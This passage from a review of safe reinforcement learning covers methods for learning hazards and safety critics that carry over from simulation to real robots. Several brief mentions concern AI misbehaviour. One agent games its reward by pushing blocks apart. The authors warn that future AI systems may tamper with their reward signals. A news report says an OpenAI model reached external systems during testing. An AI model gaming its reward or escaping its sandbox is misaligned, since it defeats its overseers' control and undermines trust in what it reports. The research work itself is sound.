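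Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and their recordings were used to train the dynamics model. For another ten hours, contractors watched short imagined clips and drew a curve rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1. They gave negative values to moments close to the edge, so the reward model learned to penalise approaching the edge as well as falling.

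The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard agent without a dynamics model ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. This count includes falls during data collection, which many two-phase experiments leave out. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes by the contractors.

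The standard agent received the true reward for each apple and a penalty for each fall, but no human recordings. The comparison therefore shows that 170 hours of human work can replace hundreds of falls. It does not show that imagined behaviour is better than other uses of the same recordings.

In another version, the agent had to avoid touching two blocks whose distance apart determined its reward signal. The standard agent barely performed the task and instead pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the cliff version.

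### Driving into danger inside the model

*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, DROPJ. A user drives a car inside the learned model and deliberately visits unsafe states, then compares pairs of clips and reports whether each is safe.

With the same kind of labels, trajectories generated by a person led to higher returns than ReQueST's at every number of labels tested. The person drove for about five minutes, whereas ReQueST's computer search took about 145 minutes to generate the clips for its best result.

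The safety reports had a separate effect. When preferences based on safety counted more than ordinary ones, the car's share of time on the grass fell from 6.3 per cent to about zero, and the average return fell from 2,423 to 2,097.

Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states during training, but their count excludes the data used to train the dynamics model. To collect that data, they recorded 600 episodes in the original game, sometimes taking unsafe actions on purpose. They recommend that such data include past failures or controlled ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. For a hazard like a cliff, they would treat states near the edge as unsafe. Their method therefore moves most of the dangerous exploration into the model but still uses a small amount of staged failure data. Neither they nor Rahtz and colleagues tested their methods on a real robot.

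### Turning a written rule into failure data

People often know what counts as unsafe even if nobody has recorded an accident. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge to train an agent from a fixed log that contains only safe behaviour. Their method, PROCO, gives a language model a description of the robot's observations and the safety rule, and has it write a short program that labels each state as safe or unsafe.

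The program must be stricter than the task's safety rule. In one task, a robot is unsafe within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The language model first used that exact limit for hazards, with a small margin for pillars, and the program labelled only 2 per cent of the safe log as unsafe. The researchers wanted between 10 and 30 per cent, so the system automatically prompted the model to be more cautious. The second program extended the hazard limit to 0.6 metres and labelled 40 per cent as unsafe, so the third reduced the limit to 0.45 metres. The program must also recognise 100 real unsafe samples that the researchers set aside for checking. The language model gets up to ten attempts, and if none passes both checks, PROCO uses the one that came closest.

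PROCO then trains several dynamics models on the safe log. Starting from a recorded state, it adds noise to the policy's action and predicts one step ahead with the five best models. If any of the five predictions is unsafe, the sample counts as a failure. For example, if the models predict that the robot will be 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.44 metres from the hazard, and the minimum safe distance is 0.45 metres, the last prediction makes the sample a failure. PROCO trains a safety critic on these synthetic failures and the relabelled log, using the worst-state recursion from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

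The strict limit also makes short predictions more useful. A robot 0.48 metres away and approaching at 0.05 metres per step, too fast to brake in time, needs four steps to come within 0.3 metres but only one to come within 0.45. PROCO can therefore identify the state as dangerous from a one-step prediction rather than a four-step one.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, 12 involving navigation and five involving speed limits. They scaled the costs so that a score of up to 1 counted as safe, which still allows some violations. The table gives averages over all 17.

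| Existing method | Cost without PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks without / with | Reward without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0 / 15 | 0.50 / 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1 / 12 | 0.38 / 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2 / 8 | 0.38 / 0.19 |

The original methods learn what is unsafe from recorded failures, but in this comparison they had none. In a fairer comparison, both FISOR and PROCO received a tenth of the unsafe data in the original collection. FISOR's average cost was still 6.89, against 0.73 with PROCO, so the synthetic failures remained useful even when a modest number of real ones were available.

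Much of the improvement came from the rule itself. Relabelling the log with the program, without generating synthetic failures, gave an average cost of 1.27, far below FISOR's 10.70. Using synthetic failures without relabelling the log gave 1.01, and using both gave 0.60. When the researchers did not ask the language model for a stricter rule, the cost was 1.51.

### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

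Sometimes nobody can state the safety rule, but an expert can demonstrate the task safely. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which learns from such demonstrations by lowering value estimates in states that do not resemble them. SafeQIL trains a network to estimate the probability φ that a state belongs to the demonstrated behaviour. In unfamiliar states, it gives less weight to the task reward and more to a penalty, log φ, which is about −0.7 when φ is 0.5 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01.

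The method also discourages value estimates above a cap taken from the most similar demonstrated state:

cap = demonstrated reward + γ × estimated value of the next demonstrated step

If the demonstrated reward is 1, the next step is worth 8 and γ is 0.99, the cap is 8.92. Training pushes an estimate of 15 down towards the cap, but the cap has no effect on an estimate of 5. High rewards in unfamiliar places therefore attract the agent less, but it can still learn which actions lead back to familiar places.

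The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations, all without violations, for each of four simulated tasks. The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, which ignores safety, and with the human demonstrator. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average safety cost. The results for the two algorithms come from test episodes over three training runs.

| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
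| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 per cent on PointGoal1, about 77 per cent on the two car tasks and 92 per cent on PointCircle2. Another baseline, VICRL, is designed to infer the hidden safety rule from the same demonstrations. It had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on every task except PointGoal1, but its reward was much lower on both car tasks.

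On three of the four tasks, the human earned more reward than SafeQIL and committed no violations. The agent therefore gave up useful actions and still entered hazards. Unfamiliarity is a poor guide to danger. An unvisited stretch of open floor can be harmless, and a state just inside a hazard can look much like a demonstrated state just outside it. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that poor coverage can make the agent either too cautious or not cautious enough.

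More demonstrations did not fix this. SafeQIL's balance between reward and cost generally got worse with two, four and eight times as many. The researchers suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions and values. They suggest giving the agent a memory of its recent movements, but have not tested this.

SafeQIL also does not prevent violations during training. The agent still acts in the environment and can enter hazards, but it never observes the safety cost. Unlike an ordinary agent, it cannot learn whether an unfamiliar state is harmful by entering it, so further experience cannot show which of the states it has learned to avoid are actually hazardous.

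### When the model is wrong about the danger

ReQueST and PROCO both depend on a dynamics model, which may be least accurate at predicting failures when its training data contain none. Rahtz and colleagues tested this. They removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, retrained the dynamics model, collected new feedback on clips it generated, and retrained the reward model. The new agents were about as safe in tests as the originals.

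The result is encouraging, but these hazards were easy to anticipate. The contractors' safe recordings showed the edge from close by, and the labels penalised getting near it. The agent could therefore avoid falling even if its model had not learned what a fall looked like. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates a safe state from a broken cup. They suggest training the model on plastic cups, or relying on the agent to stay close to behaviour that people rated highly. They tested neither approach and note that the second would fail when the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the blocks did.

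The dynamics model also generated hazards in arbitrary positions when the blocks were out of view in the first frame, so the researchers started the agent where it was likely to see the blocks. They concluded that their models were not accurate enough to show that an agent was safe before deployment. That would require simulated episodes to stay coherent from start to finish and to match the real environment closely.

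PROCO provides a clearer measurement of model error because Xue and colleagues varied how many steps the model predicts. Averaging their published costs by type of task gives:

| Steps predicted | Navigation tasks | Speed-limit tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 6.18 | 0.18 |

Longer predictions did little harm on the speed-limit tasks, where the models were relatively accurate. On the navigation tasks, the average cost was almost eight times as high with five-step predictions as with one-step predictions. Synthetic failures can therefore make an agent less safe when the model generating them is inaccurate.

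The researchers reply with a theorem that holds regardless of the model's accuracy. For any state in the log, adding PROCO either does not lower the estimated danger or keeps it above the unsafe threshold. They conclude that a bad model may needlessly reduce reward or miss some hazards, but will not cause the agent to underestimate danger in a way that makes it less safe than it would have been without PROCO.

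Most of the evidence supports this. Even with five-step predictions, FISOR with PROCO had a lower cost than FISOR alone on all 17 tasks. But the theorem covers only estimates for recorded states, not everything the finished policy does. With the standard one-step predictions, adding PROCO raised the cost in three of the 51 combinations of method and task. The largest increase was from 2.19 to 5.86, for LSPC on a task with a hopping robot.

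### What real failures still supply

Sometimes only real failures reveal that a sensible rule doesn't match the robot's sensors. In one of PROCO's tasks, a walking robot is unsafe above a speed of 2.34. The language model first wrote a program with a 5 per cent safety margin, but it missed two of the 100 real unsafe samples. The robot's observations record its speed only at the end of each step, so it could exceed the limit during a step and slow down before the reading. A 10 per cent margin still missed one sample, so the language model increased the margin to 15 per cent.

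These 100 samples are few compared with a typical training log, but more than the staged failures, probably about 18, that were enough for Recovery RL's block task. PROCO uses its samples only to check the rule, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Without checks against either the unsafe samples or the safe log, PROCO's average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.45.

Real failures also help an agent learn which dangerous-looking states are harmless. Xue and colleagues compared PROCO's safety estimates with those of a FISOR agent trained on many real failures. PROCO almost never rated a state as safe when the FISOR agent rated it as unsafe, so nearly all of the disagreements were possible false alarms by PROCO. With all the original unsafe data, FISOR alone earned more reward than FISOR with PROCO but was less safe. An engineer with that much failure data can choose either one, but without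 it FISOR with PROCO is the only reasonable option.

Neither labels nor written rules cover a hazard that nobody has thought of. ReQueST needs a person who can recognise danger in a clip, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems might tamper with their own reward signals in ways people cannot recognise. PROCO needs a description of the hazard and observations from which a program can detect it. If the robot could not sense moisture, the program would miss a floor that becomes slippery when wet, whereas a real fall would at least show that the rule was incomplete.

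## What happens when deployment differs from practice?

An agent can learn its hazards well and still be unsafe if deployment differs from practice. In recent tests, policies that met their safety limit in simulation broke it on real robots, and a critic trained on flat ground missed more than twice as many failures on uneven ground. Extra caution often helped, but only where the agent's estimates already showed some sign of danger.

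### What has to stay the same

The simulator's dynamics have to match those in deployment most closely near failure. Suppose a car learns in a simulator that it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second it stops in 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres, so its critic learns that braking 12 metres from a wall is safe. On a wet road that halves its braking, the car needs 20 metres and hits the wall. If the simulator is accurate for ordinary driving, as it may be, the error won't show until the car brakes hard.

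The kinds of hazard in practice and deployment have to match too. A critic trained only on falls from ledges has no data on glass doors, so its hazard estimates near them are unreliable.

Observations must also mean the same thing in deployment as they did in practice. If a robot's distance sensor sits on its front bumper, a reading of 30 centimetres means 30 centimetres of clearance. On a new model with the sensor 20 centimetres further back, the same reading means 10 centimetres.

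Even when all of this matches, a new task can lead the agent into states it rarely visited during practice. These states caused most of the remaining failures in Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' experiment.

### An instinct for hazards that never move

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) explicitly assume that the dangerous states are the same in every task. Their agent starts in the middle of a square map with four hazard zones and has to find one of four goals without being told where that goal is.

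The hazard-learning phase is a simulated evolution. Each of 480 agents learns to reach the goals during its own lifetime, and the agents that get close while rarely entering a hazard zone pass on their starting networks with small random changes. Each agent has a policy network, which learns during its lifetime, and an instinct network, which only evolution changes. In each direction of movement, the two combine as:

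movement = s × policy's movement + (1 − s) × instinct's movement

The instinct network also sets s, a weight between 0 and 1. The agent's movement is s times the policy's action plus (1 − s) times the instinct network's action. If the policy's action is 0.1 to the right, the instinct network's is 0.05 to the left, and s is 0.2, the agent moves (0.2 × 0.1) − (0.8 × 0.05) = −0.02, or 0.02 to the left.

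The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. It includes only violations that occurred while the agent was learning to reach a goal. Distance scores nearer zero are better.

| Agent | Violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Ordinary learning from a random start | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved policy, instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
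| Evolved instinct, random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |

Both kinds of evolved agent almost never entered a hazard zone, while the agent with no earlier hazard-learning phase did so about 76 times. However, that agent got no extra experience to make up for the missing phase, and the counts exclude all violations during evolution. The instinct mainly improved task performance, because agents evolved without one also avoided the zones but stayed far from the goals.

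In the last row, the instinct still allowed 33 violations when paired with a random policy, which suggests that it depended partly on the policy it had evolved with.

Grbic and Risi did not test the agents with the zones moved. The networks receive both the agent's coordinates and readings from eight range-finders that detect the zones. If a zone moved, an instinct based on coordinates would steer the agent around the zone's old position and let it walk into the new one, while an instinct based on the range-finders might still avoid the zone. The agents were also tested on the same four goals they had evolved with, so the experiment shows fast relearning in a familiar place more than transfer to a new one.

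### Avoiding states where simulators disagree

Engineers often use domain randomisation to prepare for mismatch, training in many versions of a simulator with different masses, friction or motor strengths. The usual safety constraint then keeps the average cost across all versions below the limit.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with ActSafe, shows that this can fail even if every simulator is close to reality. In one case, a rewarding action leads to a hazardous state 55 per cent of the time in every simulator, and the alternative does so 50 per cent of the time. The real figures are 60 and 55 per cent. If the limit is 55 per cent, the agent learns to take the rewarding action and breaks the limit in reality, where only the alternative stays within it.

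They also bound how large the gap can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × average simulator error

The error is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation. L is the maximum rate at which expected future cost changes between states. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, an average error of 0.001 per step could add about 0.1 to the total cost. Simulator errors matter most near a failure, because future cost usually changes fastest there. For example, a difference of a few centimetres can determine whether a robot falls.

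Nobody can measure the simulator's error without real data. SPiDR therefore uses disagreement between randomised copies of the simulator as a substitute. At each training step, several copies predict the next state, and the agent pays:

penalised cost = cost + λ × variance of the predictions

If four copies agree on where a gentle turn will take a car, the variance and the penalty are both zero. For a sharp turn, they predict positions of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, with a variance of 0.05. If λ is 20, the penalty is 1, the same as for a violation in many tasks. The agent learns to avoid such turns even if none of the copies predicts a crash.

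The researchers tested SPiDR on two real robots after training policies only in simulation. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, had to follow walking commands while keeping its joints out of the outer quarter of their range, where its legs could collide. Ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR met it on both.

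This safety came with little loss of performance. On the Go1, rewards fell by a similar amount for both methods between simulation and the real robot. On the car, SPiDR performed better because the policy trained with ordinary randomisation often overshot the goal. With RAMU, an earlier method designed to withstand changes in dynamics, the Go1 followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. However, RAMU was trained in a single version of the simulator, which may explain much of the difference.

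All these methods trained in simulation, so the results compare ways of using simulated experience but do not measure how much that experience helps. The researchers also tuned λ on the real robots, starting high and lowering it until the real cost came close to the limit. The first real run is safe if the starting value is high enough, but an engineer has to judge that before seeing any real data.

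Less targeted caution did not work on the car. The researchers lowered the cost limit used in simulation to 7.5 and then to zero. This reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the original limit. With the limit at zero, the training algorithm could not find a policy that satisfied it. As and colleagues add that a lower limit requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate. In a simulated version of the task, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary randomisation safe either.

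SPiDR can sometimes compensate for an error shared by every training simulator. In the simulated car task, the training model left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test model included. Of the four methods, only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

### A safety critic on uneven ground

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* measures how a critic's errors change with the terrain. The critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will avoid failure over a set number of time steps. The critic learned on flat ground, and the tests below used pushes twice as strong as those in training.

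| | Flat ground | Uneven ground |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| Average warning before a failure | 30.0 steps (0.60 s) | 24.8 steps (0.50 s) |

The critic and the strength of the pushes are the same in both columns, so the difference in results comes from the ground. On uneven ground, false reassurance more than doubled, while false alarms became slightly less common. The critic combines the more pessimistic estimates from an ensemble of five networks, but this did not make it cautious enough on unfamiliar ground. The same paper tested an earlier fall predictor, SafeFall, which missed more failures (16.8 per cent on flat ground and 24.8 per cent on uneven ground) and gave less warning.

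Despite these errors, using the critic to filter actions improved the robot's success rate when it was pushed and when its actions contained random errors. The comparison agent, PPO trained with domain randomisation, failed quickly once action errors became frequent, especially on uneven ground. The paper gives success rates and returns only as curves. Because the critic learned alongside the policy, these results do not test a separate hazard-learning phase.

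The best compromise was a critic that looked 25 steps, or half a second, ahead. Looking only one step ahead often made it react too late, while looking 50 steps ahead made it too cautious under the changed conditions, which lowered returns and sometimes success.

One version of the critic predicted the next state using the simulator's own dynamics, which can mislead the filter when deployment differs from the simulator. In one run on uneven ground, it predicted that the safety score would drop to about 0.5, but the state the robot reached scored close to 1. The filter had corrected an action that needed no correction. An error in the other direction would have hidden a real failure. The version that evaluated actions directly from recorded experience performed better under pushes, but worse when action errors were frequent.

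### Choosing the risk level during operation

Engineers who don't know how far deployment will differ from practice can postpone choosing how cautious to be. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained several walking policies on simulated flat ground, each with a different CVaR constraint on its returns. They then ran two of them, along with an ordinary PPO policy, on a real Unitree Go2. The grass surface was artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath. Each cell gives the success rate over 15 trials, then the reward per second.

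| Surface | Most cautious (α = 0.05) | Moderate (α = 0.25) | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% / 1.05 | 100% / 1.31 | 100% / 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55% / 0.95 | 70% / 1.32 | 30% / 1.18 |
| Grass | 85% / 1.01 | 60% / 1.14 | 55% / 1.09 |

A different policy had the best result on each surface. On flat ground, caution only slowed the robot down. On the ramp, the robot often lost its balance under PPO, while the most cautious policy took such short steps that it sometimes failed to climb at all. On grass, the most cautious policy kept the robot upright most often. Results were similarly mixed in simulated tests of eight changed environments. The most cautious policy earned nearly twice PPO's average return when commands arrived late, but PPO did best on a 20-degree slope.

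The robot tries each policy, then favours the one with the highest average reward plus a bonus, which is larger for policies it has tried less. It settled on PPO on flat ground and on the moderate policy on the ramp, each within about two minutes. On grass, it ruled out the most cautious policy and split its choices almost evenly between the other two, with which it fell more often.

The selector worked as designed, since the cautious policy earned the least reward per second on grass. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that selecting by reward does not favour a safer policy that earns less. The robot also has to try each policy on the new surface, so it may fall while finding out which one suits it. An engineer mainly concerned with violations would need the selector to count falls separately and start with the most cautious policy.

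A person or a planning program can also set the risk level. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) train a single policy that takes this level as an input. Their simulated robot, which has a wheeled base and an arm, must move around obstacles or pick up a cube. In one difficult case, with the cube near the limit of the robot's reach, cautious settings improved the average return over the worst fifth of attempts. Bold settings had a higher average return because the robot tried to grasp the cube sooner, but their results varied more. The most extreme settings, both cautious and bold, worked less well.

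The same study deliberately changes the observations between two policies. The first policy trains with exact measurements of the heights around the robot, which a real robot would not have. The second learns to copy the first policy's actions using images from a depth camera. In the navigation task, the difference in reward between the two stayed roughly constant across risk levels, which suggests that the cautious behaviour survived the change. However, the second policy learned from many examples of what the first would do in the situations the camera showed, whereas a critic moved to a robot with a repositioned sensor gets no such examples.

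All of these tests used simulated scenes that were new but of the same kind as the training scenes. Groom and colleagues point out that their method relies on the critic's predicted range of outcomes. It therefore accounts for randomness the critic has learned, but not for conditions absent from the critic's training.

### Hazards that the critic rates as safe

Thresholds, CVaR and runtime risk levels all rely on the agent's own estimates. Suppose a critic trained on dry floors estimates a 1 per cent risk of falling on a fast turn, but the floor is now wet and the true risk is 40 per cent. The robot accepts the turn whether its risk threshold is 0.2 or 0.05. Only a threshold below 0.01 would block the turn, but it would also block many actions that are safe enough, such as the careful walk along the ledge, which has a 3 per cent risk.

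CVaR has the same limitation. If the critic predicts five equally likely returns of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the average of the worst fifth is 8. If the 8 should have been −50, the correct average is −50, and changing the fraction cannot recover an outcome the critic did not predict.

Disagreement between models helps only if at least one of them reflects the problem. SPiDR's bound on the simulator's error includes a term for mismatch that the variance of the predictions does not capture, and SPiDR assumes that this mismatch is small. It also assumes that the predictions always differ somewhat. If every simulator predicted the same next state, the variance would be zero however wrong they all were.

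General habits such as moving slowly or keeping a wide distance can still prevent some of these accidents, because they don't depend on recognising the particular hazard. A slower robot might get round the wet corner safely. But the habit has to suit the hazard. On the ramp, the most cautious walking policy took short steps and succeeded less often than the moderate one.

The lasting remedy is data from the real conditions. SOOPER, for instance, keeps learning after deployment and uses its starting policy as a fallback. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a task with camera images, where the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart without leaving a permitted range. The starting policy was trained under altered dynamics, but the agent reached near-optimal performance under the true ones while staying within the safety limit. The safety guarantee requires the starting policy to be safe under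 every version of the dynamics that the agent initially considers possible. If the true dynamics are not among them, the fallback may be unsafe too.

### Keeping practice failures contained

A hazard-learning phase also relies on practice failures staying inside the practice environment. A simulated fall cannot damage a real robot, but an agent that runs code may be able to affect systems outside its test environment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, and OpenAI says that after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

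The transfer experiments above used robots and simple simulated agents, so they don't show whether a language-model agent that practised harmful actions in a sandbox would be more restrained elsewhere.
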